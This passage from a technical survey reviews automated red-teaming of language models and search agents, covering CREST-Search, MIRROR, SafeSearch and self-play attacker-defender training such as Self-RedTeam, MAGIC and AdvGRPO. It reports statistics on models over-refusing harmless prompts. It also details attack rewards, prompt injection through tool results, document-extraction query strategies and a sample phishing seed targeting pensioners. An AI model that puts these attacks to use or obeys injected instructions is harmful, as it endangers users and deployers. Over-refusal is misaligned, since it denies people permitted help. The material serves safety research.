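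The 80.5% figure may also include pages that pose little danger. The definition of violence covers any content depicting death or physical assault, which would fit many news reports, and one flag from either moderation model was enough. The comparison included no set of ordinary questions on the same subjects, so it is hard to know how many of the flagged pages a normal user would have seen anyway.

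### What fine-tuning added

Ou and colleagues measured the effect of fine-tuning by changing only the query-writing model. The zero-shot model's prompt contained only instructions, while the few-shot model's prompt also included a few successful queries.

| Query-writing model | Risk detected (%) | Toxic queries (%) | Self-BLEU | Cost per 100 queries | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
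| Zero-shot | 31.1 | 7.7 | 0.45 | $4.10 | 128.5 |
| Few-shot | 49.3 | 12.2 | 0.75 | $2.70 | 89.1 |
| Fine-tuned | 80.5 | 23.6 | 0.59 | $1.50 | 49.6 |

Examples in the prompt account for a little over a third of the improvement, and fine-tuning accounts for the rest. The fine-tuned model is also cheaper, probably because its queries need fewer rounds of refinement. Dividing cost by successes gives about 13 cents per successful query for the zero-shot model and about 2 cents for the fine-tuned one. These figures appear to exclude the one-time cost of building WebSearch-Harm.

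By self-BLEU, the zero-shot model's queries are more varied than the fine-tuned model's, although Ou and colleagues describe the fine-tuned model's queries as the most diverse of the three. Fine-tuning therefore raised the success rate but made the queries somewhat less varied, a milder form of the collapse that Perez and colleagues saw with reinforcement learning. The few-shot model's queries were the most repetitive, perhaps because they stayed close to the examples in its prompt.

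Raising the limit on refinement rounds from one to ten increased the success rate for harassment from 34.6% to 73.8%, while cost and time grew almost in proportion to the number of rounds. Ou and colleagues do not state which query-writing model they used in that test, so it is unclear how often the fine-tuned model succeeds on its first draft, which would be the best measure of what it learned.

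The CREST-Search paper also suggests fine-tuning search models on the adversarial queries to make the models safer, but warns that this must not make them less useful for harmless requests. The paper does not test this, and CREST-Search does not write benign queries that could guard against over-refusal.

### Reinforcement learning and the search step

A search of the literature up to December 2026 found no attacker trained by reinforcement learning whose queries passed through a retriever during training, and therefore none that learned to write benign queries in that setting. Such a system may exist.

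*RIPRAG* (2025) uses reinforcement learning against a black-box RAG system, but its attacker writes poisoned documents, not queries. The attacker in *Learning to Attack and Defend* writes the user's prompt, but it was trained against chat models without retrieval. *SIRAJ* (2025) trains an attacker for agents that use tools. A large model first generates attacks, a smaller model learns to imitate the successful ones through supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning then improves the smaller model. This more than doubled the success rate of Qwen3-8B, which overtook the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, and both training stages contributed. CREST-Search stops after the equivalent of the supervised stage. *SIRAJ*'s results make it plausible that adding reinforcement learning with live search in the loop would improve CREST-Search's query-writing model, but they come from a different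 kind of target.

Other systems search for good queries without training an attacker. Singh, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *MIRROR*, attack a RAG assistant by Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a branching set of drafts and spends more effort on promising branches. At each draft, the program chooses among edits such as rephrasing the text or adding a persona. It picks the edit a with the highest value of

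Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)).

Q(a) is the edit's average score so far, n(a) is the number of times the program has tried it, and N is the number of visits to the current draft. P(a) is higher for edits that worked in similar past attacks, and the constant c is √2. Suppose N is 9 and two edits both have a P of 0.2. One edit has been tried four times with an average score of 0.5, so its value is about 0.67. The other is untried, so its Q is zero, but its value is about 0.85, so the program tries it next. Most of these trials run on a language model that imitates the target. The real target receives at most eight queries per text attack, and whether an attack has succeeded depends only on the real target's replies.

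MIRROR reports that other methods often succeed by copying, so it also rejects any draft that matches a stored attack. The table gives success rates in per cent on 100 cases of each kind. In the "poisoned context" cases, the prompt contains a harmful passage and the attacker writes the query that goes with it.

| Method | Poisoned context | Poisoned context, copies removed | Direct query |
|---|---|---|---|
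| GCG | 79 | 79 | 1 |
| PAIR | 77 | 7 | 3 |
| TAP | 72 | 6 | 0 |
| Fresh prompts | 63 | 63 | 24 |
| Reused stored attacks | 58 | 9 | 20 |
| MIRROR | 47 | 47 | 31 |

Removing copies reduces PAIR from 77% to 7%, so nearly all of its successes were copies. The check ignores minor formatting differences but otherwise catches only exact copies, so a close paraphrase would still count as new. MIRROR's advantage on direct queries is less certain, because with 100 cases the gap between 31% and 24% could easily be chance. More importantly for RAG, neither kind of attack depends on retrieval. Direct queries bypass the retriever, and the test program inserts the poisoned passage directly into the prompt.

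Attacks that try to copy a system's private documents do depend on retrieval. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a series of queries in which the attacker keeps the same command to reproduce the documents and changes the text that steers the retriever. Over n queries, the attacker collects

Ω = C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ,

where Cᵢ is the set of passages recovered from the i-th answer. A query that returns only known passages adds nothing to Ω, so the attacker has to keep moving to new parts of the collection.

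Published methods generate queries in different ways. *ALDEN* (2026) estimates how the hidden documents are distributed and uses active learning to select each new query for what it is likely to reveal. *Connect the Dots* (2026) guides further queries with a knowledge graph, a map of the things mentioned in the recovered text and how they relate. *SNAPRAG* (2026) changes individual tokens with a program on the attacker's own computer and needs no language model to write queries. The number of new passages a query recovers would also make a convenient reward for reinforcement learning, because it distinguishes better attempts from worse ones and no judge has to decide whether an answer is harmful.

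*Connect the Dots* notes that many real systems also rewrite the query before they search, or generate several paraphrases and search for each. An attacker tuned to exact wording could then stop working, whereas one trained on the complete system would at least receive a reward that reflects the rewriting.

### Rewording a question without changing its meaning

Queries can also make a RAG system fail without asking for anything harmful. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) looked for rewordings of ordinary questions that lead a model to give answers unfaithful to its documents, a failure they call intrinsic hallucination. The reworded questions are still benign, so refusing to answer them is not a defence.

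A rewording q′ counts only if q′ implies the original question q and q implies q′, as judged by a language model. Sharma and colleagues also assume that the retriever is fixed, meaning that both versions retrieve the same documents:

R(q′, D) = R(q, D).

Under this assumption, any change in the answer must come from the language model. But the assumption leaves out the search step, which weakened the suffixes that An and colleagues had tuned on fixed passages. A natural paraphrase would probably change the search results less than a string of odd tokens, but new documents could still weaken the attack or add a retrieval failure.

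Sharma and colleagues adapted existing attack methods and trained no attacker. GCG and AutoDAN replace individual words, while PAIR and SECA use a language model to propose rewordings. SRA leaves the question intact and adds up to three tokens, which the researchers treat as preserving its meaning. In their version of PAIR, the reward is

R = S_hall − λ(1 − S_eq).

S_hall is the number of hallucination criteria, out of five, that the answer meets. S_eq is 1 if the rewording keeps the meaning and 0 otherwise. λ is a large number, so the penalty for changing the meaning outweighs any gain from a bad answer. The same formula could serve as a reward for reinforcement learning, but here it only guides a prompted attacker.

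The tests used samples of 100 questions from three datasets. The success rate is the share of questions that the model first answered faithfully and then answered unfaithfully after rewording. On five small open models, word replacement was weak, reaching at most 10.7% with AutoDAN and 27.3% with GCG. PAIR reached 48.1%, SECA 60.7% and SRA 81.5%, each on the model and dataset where it did best. Five closed models were also vulnerable. When SECA reworded questions from the FaithEval dataset, GPT-5-mini's share of faithful answers fell from 72% to 22%. SECA succeeded against GPT-5-chat only 10% of the time on the ANAH-v2 dataset, which has shorter documents and easier questions.

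Not all the failures counted in these rates are invented facts. FaithEval gives the model passages written to contradict common knowledge, so an answer that counts as unfaithful may be true. The researchers also count it as a failure when a model wrongly declines to answer. For open models, they tuned SECA's rewordings towards the reply "Unable to answer", and 56.4% of its successes involved declining or hedging. For closed models, SECA used a judge's score instead, and 22.7% of its successes involved declining or hedging, 28.7% faulty reasoning, and 10.7% unsupported or fabricated content. The results are better evidence that wording affects how reliably models use documents than that it makes them fabricate.

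Two people checked 150 examples against the automated judges. They agreed strongly with the judge on hallucination (kappa 0.80 and 0.86), but less on whether the meaning had stayed the same (0.68 and 0.64). Some successful attacks may therefore have changed the question slightly. PAIR's instructions make this more likely because they encourage the attacker to introduce ambiguity and subtle hints.

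### Harmless questions and one unreliable page

Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAFESEARCH*, take the opposite approach to CREST-Search. Their benchmark keeps the user's query benign and adds one unreliable page to the search results. (A separate method for training safer search agents has the same name.)

Two initial tests examined whether bad search results are a realistic problem. In the first, GPT-4.1 judged 4.3% of 8,933 highly ranked results to be probable content farms, sites that publish shallow articles to attract search traffic. In the second, Qwen3-8B answered 1,000 yes-or-no health questions with and without search. Search changed 46 of its answers, mostly towards accepting risky or unproven treatments.

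The benchmark covers five risks: hidden advertising, bias, harmful instructions, indirect prompt injection and misinformation. To make a test case, o4-mini generates a realistic situation, outlines how a page could mislead the agent, and then writes instructions for creating the page and a checklist for judging the answer. The researchers then run the case on a search agent based on Qwen3-8B and keep it only if the agent gives the unsafe answer when the page is present but not when it is absent.

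Most drafts fail this test. Dong and colleagues generated 2,590 drafts to obtain 300 cases, 60 for each risk. That is nearly nine drafts per case on average, and they also had to run trials to filter the drafts. Advertising took about three drafts per case and prompt injection about fifteen. The finished cases are reusable because the program can write each misleading page again with a current date.

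During a test, the program adds the page after the top five real search results. Dong and colleagues tried 17 models in three agent designs, though only some of the models in the third:

- **Search workflow:** the system searches once with the user's exact words and gives the results to the model.
- **Tool calling:** the model decides what to search for and can search up to three times.
- **Deep research:** the system divides the question into parts, searches for each, and reviews the findings before it either searches again or answers.

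In the two designs that can search repeatedly, the unreliable page appears only in the first search, which gives the agent a chance to find better evidence. The table shows the attack success rate (%) for four models tested in all three designs.

| Model | Search workflow | Tool calling | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.5 | 77.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.5 | 70.8 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.1 | 65.8 | 44.7 |
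| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.8 | 64.8 | 30.6 |

GPT-4.1-mini had the highest rate in the study, at 90.5%. The model mattered even more than the agent design. With tool calling, the rate was 4.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4.9% for GPT-5-mini and 5.0% for GPT-5. All these models date from 2025, and the rates may not hold for newer ones.

The 90.5% is not directly comparable with CREST-Search's 80.5%. Dong and colleagues count only unsafe answers, while most of CREST-Search's successes are harmless answers with a harmful link. CREST-Search must also get the search engine to find a harmful page, whereas the SafeSearch benchmark guarantees that one appears. SafeSearch's rates therefore describe what happens after an unreliable page reaches the agent, not how often one does.

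The filtering also raises the rates, since every case had already worked against Qwen3-8B. In a separate test by Dong and colleagues, GPT-5-mini at its medium reasoning setting failed 30.9% of the advertising cases that had also worked against it at its lowest setting, and 6.2% of those that had worked only against Qwen3-8B. A developer could use such filtering to make harder tests as models improve, but the success rates would depend heavily on which model was used to filter the cases.

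The checklists make judging more consistent than in RAG-Safety-Bench, where safety judges disagreed widely on some subjects. Five different judge models scored the same 500 answers, and the attack success rates they measured ranged from 45.0% to 47.4%. Each judge checked for a specific bad outcome rather than deciding what counts as harmful in general. In a separate check of 200 answers, two human reviewers agreed with the benchmark's usual judge 96% and 98% of the time.

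Dong and colleagues also tried two simple defences. Warning the agent that some websites might be unreliable had little effect. Filtering the search results with GPT-4.1-mini before the agent saw them reduced attack success by about half, although the filter caught only 44.2% of the unreliable pages. GPT-4.1-mini was also the most easily misled model when answering questions itself, so it could recognise some bad pages when asked to look for them but often failed to use that ability while answering.

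## Attackers that rewrite both harmful and harmless prompts

If an attacker sends only harmful prompts, a defender training against it can earn the highest possible reward by refusing everything, without learning what makes a request harmful. Several systems therefore give the attacker both harmful and benign seeds, which are short, plain prompts for it to rewrite. The attacker makes the harmful seeds look innocent and the benign seeds look suspicious, while keeping the benign ones free of any harmful request. The defender then can't judge a prompt by its style and has to work out what it asks for.

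Plain benign prompts alone may not teach a model to answer harmless prompts that are worded like attacks. In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on plain harmful and plain benign prompts, with no attacker. The trained model answered 99.6% of the plain harmless questions in the XSTest benchmark. But it had learned to refuse unusual wording, and answered only 49.6% of harmless prompts written in the style of an attack, down from 99.2% before training.

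In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also trained Qwen2.5-7B on plain harmful and harmless prompts, but their model still answered 98.5% of the attack-style harmless prompts. However, 59.4% of disguised harmful prompts succeeded against it, compared with at most 13% against the model that Wen and colleagues trained. The two studies used different judges, but plain harmless prompts may prevent over-refusal only when training pushes the model less strongly towards refusal.

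Neither team used retrieval. Their defenders read a prompt and answer it without any documents.

### One model in both roles

Liu and colleagues call their system Self-RedTeam. One model plays both attacker and defender, and each round has four steps:

1. The model receives a seed and an instruction to rewrite it. It reasons in private and then outputs the new prompt.
2. The same model, now acting as defender, receives only the new prompt. It again reasons in private and then answers.
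3. A judge model, WildGuard, decides whether the new prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal.
4. These labels determine a reward for each role, and both rewards update the same weights.

The 26,000 seeds are half harmful and half benign. The attacker rewrites half of each kind, and the rest go to the defender unchanged, so the defender trains on both plain and rewritten prompts. The learning algorithm resembles GRPO but needs only one attack per seed, because it compares each attack with the rest of the batch.

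For two terms of the reward, the attacker receives the negative of what the defender receives. The harm term rewards the defender for a harmless answer and penalizes it for a harmful one. The refusal term rewards the defender for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a benign one, and penalizes it for doing the opposite. The attacker therefore benefits when the defender refuses a benign prompt.

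The attacker is also rewarded if its new prompt keeps the seed's label, harmful or benign, and penalized if the label changes. This keeps the mix of prompts balanced. Keeping the label is hard, and when Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, the share of rewrites that kept it fell to about 60%. The reward doesn't depend on the topic, so a request about one crime could become a request about another and still earn it, although the attacker's instructions tell it to stay on topic.

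### A seed pair through the rewards

MAGIC, the system by Wen and colleagues, has the same harm and refusal terms. The harm term is worth 1.0 and the refusal term 0.5, and the attacker earns another 0.5 for correctly formatted output. An invented pair of seeds shows how these add up:

- **Harmful:** "Write a text message that tricks pensioners into revealing their bank passwords."
- **Benign:** "Write a text message warning pensioners about strangers who ask for their bank passwords."

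The attacker might present the harmful request as material for a fraud-awareness class and the benign one as coming from a retired con artist. If the attacker keeps to the format, the rewards are as follows.

| Seed | Defender's answer | Harm term | Refusal term | Defender's total | Attacker's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | +1.0 | +0.5 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Harmful | Writes the deceptive message | −1.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | +2.0 |
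| Harmful | Gives safety advice instead | +1.0 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| Benign | Writes the warning | +1.0 | +0.5 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Benign | Refuses | +1.0 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0.0 |

If all the seeds were harmful, a defender that refused everything would always earn the maximum of 1.5. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless seeds, it would average 1.0, while a defender that always chose correctly would average 1.5.

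Refusal is still the safer choice when the defender is unsure. Suppose a prompt has probability p of being harmful. The expected reward is 0.5 + p for refusing and 1.5 − 3p for complying, so refusing is better when p is above one quarter. GRPO, which MAGIC uses, reduces this bias because dividing by the standard deviation removes differences in scale between prompts. The 1.0 gap between answering and refusing a benign prompt then counts as much as the 3.0 gap on a harmful one, so the break-even point moves to about one half.

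The attacker's rewards change in the same way. One refusal among four rewrites of the benign seed gives the same advantage as one harmful answer among four rewrites of the harmful seed, although the harmful answer earns a larger raw reward.

In the table, the defender also gets less reward for safety advice than for a flat refusal. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains the judge as a third role, teaching it to distinguish unsafe answers, simple refusals and useful guidance.

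MAGIC and Self-RedTeam differ in how they score a rewrite that changes the request too much. Suppose the attacker drops the deception from the harmful seed and asks for an ordinary reminder from a bank. MAGIC still uses the seed's label, so the defender gets 1.5 for refusing this harmless request and only 0.5 for answering it. The attacker gets 0 if the defender answers, compared with −1.0 for a proper refusal, which encourages such rewrites. MAGIC instructs the attacker to keep the prompt harmful, but its reward does not enforce this. Self-RedTeam bases the refusal term on the judge's label for the rewritten prompt, which avoids the problem if the judge is right.

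### What self-play achieved

Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training on plain prompts only. In the versions below, they also trained the model on its own ordinary helpful answers to preserve its conversational ability. The table gives percentages on disguised harmful prompts and attack-style benign prompts from WildJailbreak, the dataset that also supplied the seeds.

| Model | Attack success: original | Plain prompts | Self-play | Benign answered: original | Plain prompts | Self-play |
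|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6 | 65.5 | 53.9 | 99.2 | 98.5 | 96.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 | 56.6 | 48.9 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2 | 50.5 | 37.2 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 96.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 25.9 | 21.4 | 98.4 | 94.1 | 93.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safeguards removed | 99.1 | 43.2 | 24.0 | 99.2 | 89.4 | 80.6 |

Self-play gave the lowest attack success rate for every model, but also the most refusals of attack-style benign prompts. The extra refusals were few, except in the Llama model that started without safeguards. On XSTest's plain benign questions, the other four models refused less often than before training.

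The protection partly extended to attack methods not used in training. For Qwen2.5-14B, the success rate of PAIR fell from 21.8% to 10.8%, and that of X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack, fell from 76% to 66%.

Benign seeds do not guarantee low over-refusal. When Liu and colleagues removed both the private reasoning and the training on helpful answers, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 52.8% of the attack-style benign prompts. It answered 85.2% when they removed only the training on helpful answers. Removing the reasoning affected the Qwen models much less.

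Self-play also kept the attacks varied. GPT-4o sorted about 250 attacks from each of two attackers into 35 known tactics. The attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic, placing the request in a detailed story, for 86.3% of its attacks. The self-play attacker's most common tactic made up only 29.8%. Liu and colleagues also calculated an effective number of tactics,

2ᴴ, where H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

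and pᵢ is the share of attacks using tactic i. Using four tactics equally would give an effective number of 4. The result was 4.6 for self-play and 1.9 for the attacker with a fixed defender.

Most of this benefit comes from avoiding collapse. On a measure based on similarity of meaning, the self-play attacks were 17.8% more diverse than those of the attacker with a fixed defender, but only 4.1% more diverse than those of the untrained model. Self-play probably avoids collapse because a tactic stops earning rewards once the defender learns to resist it, so the attacker has to find another.

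Liu and colleagues also prove that in an idealised version of the game, no prompt draws an unsafe answer at a Nash equilibrium. At such an equilibrium, neither the attacker nor the defender can do better by changing only its own strategy. If some prompt did draw an unsafe answer, the attacker could send it every time, and the defender could then do better by refusing everything. Wen and colleagues point out that this guarantee covers only the average over a model's random answers to a prompt, and they prove a version that covers each answer. Both proofs assume the judge's verdicts are correct, and neither shows that training reaches an equilibrium.

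### Separate models and a supervised start

Wen and colleagues argue that one model cannot learn to be both attacker and defender well, because the roles' opposite goals require conflicting changes to the same weights. In Self-RedTeam, the Llama-3.1-8B attacker refused 25.3% of requests to rewrite a prompt, while the Qwen attackers refused almost none. Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to Llama's existing tendency to refuse. Wen and colleagues had a similar problem with Llama even when the attacker was a separate model, so shared weights are not the only cause.

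MAGIC therefore uses two models, an attacker and a defender, and first trains the attacker on examples. These include 8,800 disguised harmful prompts from the SorryBench dataset, each with reasoning written by Gemini-2.5-Pro that leads from the plain request to the disguised one. Another 20,000 examples pair benign prompts with suspicious-looking versions written by Qwen2.5-Max. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the attacker rewrites prompts drawn from 15,000 harmful and 15,000 benign seeds. The two models take turns training, switching every 15 steps, while the other stays fixed.

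The next table compares the two systems in percentages. Qwen3Guard judged the results except in the two rows marked GPT-4o.

| Test | 7B: original | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC | 14B: original | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success of disguised harmful prompts | 70.1 | 44.2 | 19.8 | 58.3 | 40.2 | 7.6 |
| Success of plain harmful prompts | 25.0 | 4.7 | 1.9 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Success of plain harmful prompts (GPT-4o) | 25.6 | 19.4 | 13.4 | 17.8 | 11.3 | 6.3 |
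| Success of PAIR (GPT-4o) | 44.4 | 31.9 | 25.3 | 31.9 | 25.3 | 21.9 |
| Attack-style benign prompts answered | 99.2 | 98.0 | 96.8 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 94.4 |
| Plain benign prompts answered | 94.0 | 90.4 | 94.5 | 93.6 | 92.4 | 88.8 |

MAGIC is safer than Self-RedTeam at both sizes, but its 14B version refuses 11.2% of plain benign prompts, compared with 7.6% for Self-RedTeam.

The measured improvement depends heavily on the judge. On the same 320 plain prompts from HarmBench, the two judges put the attack success rate for the original 7B model at 25.0% and 25.6%. After MAGIC's training, the rate fell by more than nine tenths according to Qwen3Guard but by roughly half according to GPT-4o. Qwen3Guard also supplied MAGIC's training rewards, so the defender may have learned some of that judge's errors. However, Self-RedTeam trained with WildGuard and shows a similar gap, so Qwen3Guard and WildGuard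 may share some weaknesses. MAGIC still outperformed Self-RedTeam under GPT-4o on plain prompts and against all five attack methods, at both model sizes.

The comparison doesn't show that separate weights caused MAGIC's lead, because the systems also differ in judge, learning algorithm and starting data. Wen and colleagues tested the supervised start separately on the 7B model. Without it, attack success on disguised harmful prompts fell from 19.8% to 8.0%, but the share of attack-style benign prompts that the defender answered also fell, from 96.8% to 87.6%. A more capable attacker apparently helped mainly by supplying better benign rewrites.

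### Attacks that arrive through tools

*AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to agents that use tools. Its attacker writes a whole task: the user's query, the tool descriptions and the tool results. Any of these can contain an attack. For example, a tool result can include a retrieved document with hidden instructions or false claims. No retriever selects this document, because the attacker writes the tool's output directly.

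Both attacker and defender start from Qwen3-8B. The attacker first learns from roughly 10,000 adversarial and 10,000 benign examples. Joint reinforcement learning then uses 6,000 harmful ("red-team") and 6,000 benign seeds. For each seed, the attacker writes five tasks and the defender attempts each one eight times.

A judge model gives each attempt +1 or −1 for safety and +1 or −1 for completing the legitimate part of the task. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a report that contains an injected instruction to email private data. The defender scores +2 if it writes a correct summary and ignores the instruction. It scores 0 if it refuses the whole task or if it writes the summary but sends the data. For an entirely harmful request, a safe refusal earns +2. The attacker's reward for each task is the negative of the defender's average score.

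This reward suits RAG better than a single label for the whole prompt, because a harmless question can arrive with a harmful document. But the benign seeds serve a different purpose from those in Self-RedTeam and MAGIC, because Wang and colleagues do not tell the attacker to make benign tasks look suspicious. The attacker gets a higher reward when the defender fails these tasks, so it may learn to make them difficult instead. That could explain why training also improved general tool use, but it gives the defender less direct practice at avoiding over-refusal. Wang and colleagues did not test the defender on harmless tasks that look harmful.

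### Fixed and updated attackers

Liu and colleagues' comparison cannot show whether the attacker needs to keep learning, because the model trained on plain prompts saw no rewritten ones. Wang and colleagues test this better by including a fixed attacker. It has the same supervised start as the attacker that keeps learning and writes new tasks throughout the defender's training, but its weights never change. The table shows the defender's results in percentages. In the last column, training also gives some tasks more weight than others.

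| Benchmark | Original model | Fixed attacker | Updated attacker | Updated attacker, with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench, attack success | 49.1 | 31.0 | 22.9 | 17.8 |
| MCP Security Bench, attack success | 60.4 | 38.6 | 32.9 | 31.3 |
| ALFWorld, tasks completed | 30.3 | 30.9 | 36.7 | 43.7 |
| ToolHop, correct answers | 21.8 | 39.4 | 40.1 | 48.0 |

Training against the fixed attacker produces the largest reduction in attack success on both safety benchmarks. Updating the attacker lowers attack success by a further 8.1 and 5.7 percentage points. On Agent-SafetyBench, this difference is far larger than the standard deviation across three runs, which was about 0.3 points.

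The weighting addresses a weakness in the attacker's reward. A task that makes all eight attempts fail completely gives the attacker its highest reward but teaches the defender nothing, because GRPO finds no difference between the attempts. Wang and colleagues therefore multiply the advantages for task i, in both models, by

wᵢ = 1 + 0.5 × (σᵢ − σ̄) / max |σⱼ − σ̄|.

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of the defender's rewards on task i, σ̄ is the average of σᵢ over the five tasks from one seed, and the maximum is over the same five tasks. Tasks with mixed results receive a weight of up to 1.5, and the weight for tasks with uniform results can fall to 0.5. Applying the weights only to the attacker reduced attack success on Agent-SafetyBench further, to 14.1%, but the defender then completed only 29.1% of the ALFWorld tasks.

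The benefit was much smaller on AgentDojo, which tests instructions hidden in tool output, an attack closer to a poisoned document in RAG. Attack success fell from 22.2% to 6.7% with the fixed attacker, and only slightly further, to 6.2%, with the updated attacker and weighting. However, the share of user tasks completed under attack rose from 61.4% to 66.5%.

Wen and colleagues also tried a fixed attacker and found a different benefit from updating it. On Qwen2.5-7B, the fixed attacker produced a defender with lower attack success on disguised harmful prompts (12.7%, compared with 19.8% when the attacker was updated). But that defender answered only 81.2% of plain benign prompts, compared with 94.5% with an updated attacker. The same pattern appeared with Llama-3.1-8B. This may be because an updated attacker keeps generating benign prompts that the current defender wrongly refuses, which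 are the examples most useful for training it.

Updating the attacker also makes it a stronger test. Against the original Qwen3-8B, AgentSafeEvo's attacker succeeded 55.8% of the time after supervised training and 92.6% after joint training. Its success rate against GPT-5, which it had never trained against, rose from 12.3% to 22.5%. The final defender reduced the final attacker's success rate to 49.8%.

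### Adding a retriever

None of these systems included a retriever when training its attacker. In RAG, rewriting a prompt would also change which documents the model sees. For example, setting a request in a fraud-awareness class adds words that may retrieve pages on preventing fraud. Those pages could make a harmful answer less likely, or supply details that make a harmful answer more useful. Rewrites learned without retrieval may therefore work less well in RAG, as happened with the token-search attacks that An and colleagues tested.

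Retrieval also complicates the refusal term. If the defender correctly replies that the documents lack the answer, a judge may count that as a refusal. On a benign seed, the attacker would then earn a reward for wording that retrieves useless passages, and the defender would lose reward for a correct reply. Further training could teach the defender to invent answers. One remedy is to penalize refusals of benign prompts only when the retrieved passages contain an answer.

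The documents would also need harmful and harmless versions. The defender could get the same benign question twice, once with only sound passages and once with a poisoned document among them. Maskey and colleagues showed that contaminated passages can make a model refuse a harmless question, so the defender would earn the full reward only if it answered correctly both times.

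## How the attacker's reward is designed

Self-RedTeam and MAGIC base their rewards on yes-or-no verdicts, so most failed attacks on a harmful goal earn much the same reward. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft, June 2026) presents AdvGRPO, which uses graded scores and also scores the attacker's own text. Graded scores give an attacker more to learn from, but also more ways to earn reward without causing a real failure. AdvGRPO attacks chat models that don't use retrieval.

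### Scoring the target's answer

A judge model, GPT-4.1, reads the target's answer and gives it three scores from 0 to 10. The score a measures how well the answer addresses the harmful goal, c how harmful its content is, and d how detailed it is. The attack reward is

A = a(c + d) / 200.

With a = 8, c = 6 and d = 7, the reward is 8 × 13 / 200 = 0.52. If a = 0, the reward is zero however harmful or detailed the answer is, so the attacker gains nothing by drawing out harmful text on another subject. The reward for a refusal is also close to zero.

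Because the formula adds c and d, a harmless answer can still earn a partial reward. With a = 8, c = 0 and d = 7, it earns 0.28. Partial rewards give GRPO differences to compare early in training, when real successes are rare. But a harmless answer with top marks for relevance and detail would earn 0.5, so the average reward can rise without more answers being harmful. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore measured the trained attackers with a separate classifier.

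### Scoring the attacker's prompt

The attack reward depends only on the answer, so it gives no direct feedback on a badly written prompt. GPT-4.1 therefore also scores the prompt for faithfulness to the goal (f), use of the assigned strategy (s) and coherence (h):

P = f(s + h) / 200.

A fluent prompt that has drifted to an easier request might score f = 1, s = 9 and h = 9, for a reward of 0.09. If f were 9 and the other scores stayed the same, the reward would be 0.81. Self-RedTeam's reward has no such safeguard against this drift.

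Attackers that reason before writing also receive a score for their reasoning. This score rewards short reasoning that stays focused on the goal, and drops to zero if the model decides against attacking. Qwen3.5-9B needed this because, before training, it typically deliberated at length and then refused to write an attack. The attack reward has a weight of 1, and the other two have weights of 0.5 each.

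### Why the scores are normalised separately

Adding the scores before applying GRPO can give the wrong result, because the score that varies most within a group dominates the total. In the following example of four invented attacks on one goal, "added first" means GRPO normalises the weighted total, and "normalised first" means each score is normalised before the weighted addition.

| Attack | A | P | Weighted total | Advantage, added first | Advantage, normalised first |
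|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −1.26 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | +0.63 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.63 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | +1.26 | +1.5 |

Attack 2 is well written but gets nothing from the target, while attack 3 is clumsy but makes slight progress. Adding the scores before normalising them pushes the attacker towards attack 2 and away from attack 3. Normalising first reverses this, because both scores then have the same spread and the larger weight on A takes effect. Finally, AdvGRPO rescales the sums across the whole training batch.

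Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, proposed this method for training with several rewards and tested it on tool use, mathematics and coding. They also found that a model often optimises the easiest reward, however the rewards are weighted, so they give the easy reward only once the hard one has passed a threshold. AdvGRPO does not make P depend on A in this way, so the attacker can earn prompt reward even when every attack fails, which keeps training going against a strong target. However, normalising each score also magnifies noise. If the attack scores in a group differ by only 0.01 because the judge is inconsistent, the method treats that difference as if it were large.

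*David vs. Goliath*, a system for attacking agents that use tools, combines its rewards differently. According to *David vs. Goliath* (2026), its reward is

R = (success + shaping) × penalties.

The attacker earns 1 point if the state of the environment shows that the attack worked, and 0 otherwise. A judge adds up to 1 point for a coherent strategy, even if the attack fails, and a refusal by the target halves the total. The judge's score can therefore guide the attacker but doesn't affect whether an attack counts as a success. Removing this score lowered the attacker's success rate on the hardest held-out tasks from 67.0% to 58.5%. The formula can still rank a failed attack above a successful one, since a failed attack with full marks for strategy earns 1.0, while a successful one with 0.5 for strategy and one refusal along the way earns 0.75.

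### From single prompts to co-training

AdvGRPO's training has three stages:

1. **Single-turn attacker.** The attacker writes eight separate prompts for each harmful goal, and GPT-4.1 answers them as a fixed target. Harmful goals come from the AdvBench dataset.
2. **Multi-turn attacker.** Training continues from the single-turn attacker, with conversations of up to three turns. The attacker reads each answer before writing its next message. Each turn earns its own reward, and the conversation ends early if the attack reward exceeds 0.9.
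3. **Co-training.** The attacker and a Qwen2.5-7B defender take turns training, switching every ten steps. Half of the defender's goals are harmful and half are benign.

For a harmful goal, the defender's reward is 1 − A. For a benign goal, it is

H = ad / 100,

where a and d again measure relevance and detail. A relevant, detailed answer with a = 8 and d = 7 earns 0.56, while a refusal earns about zero. As in MAGIC, the defender earns more for flatly refusing a harmful request than for giving detailed safety advice, here because relevance and detail both raise A.

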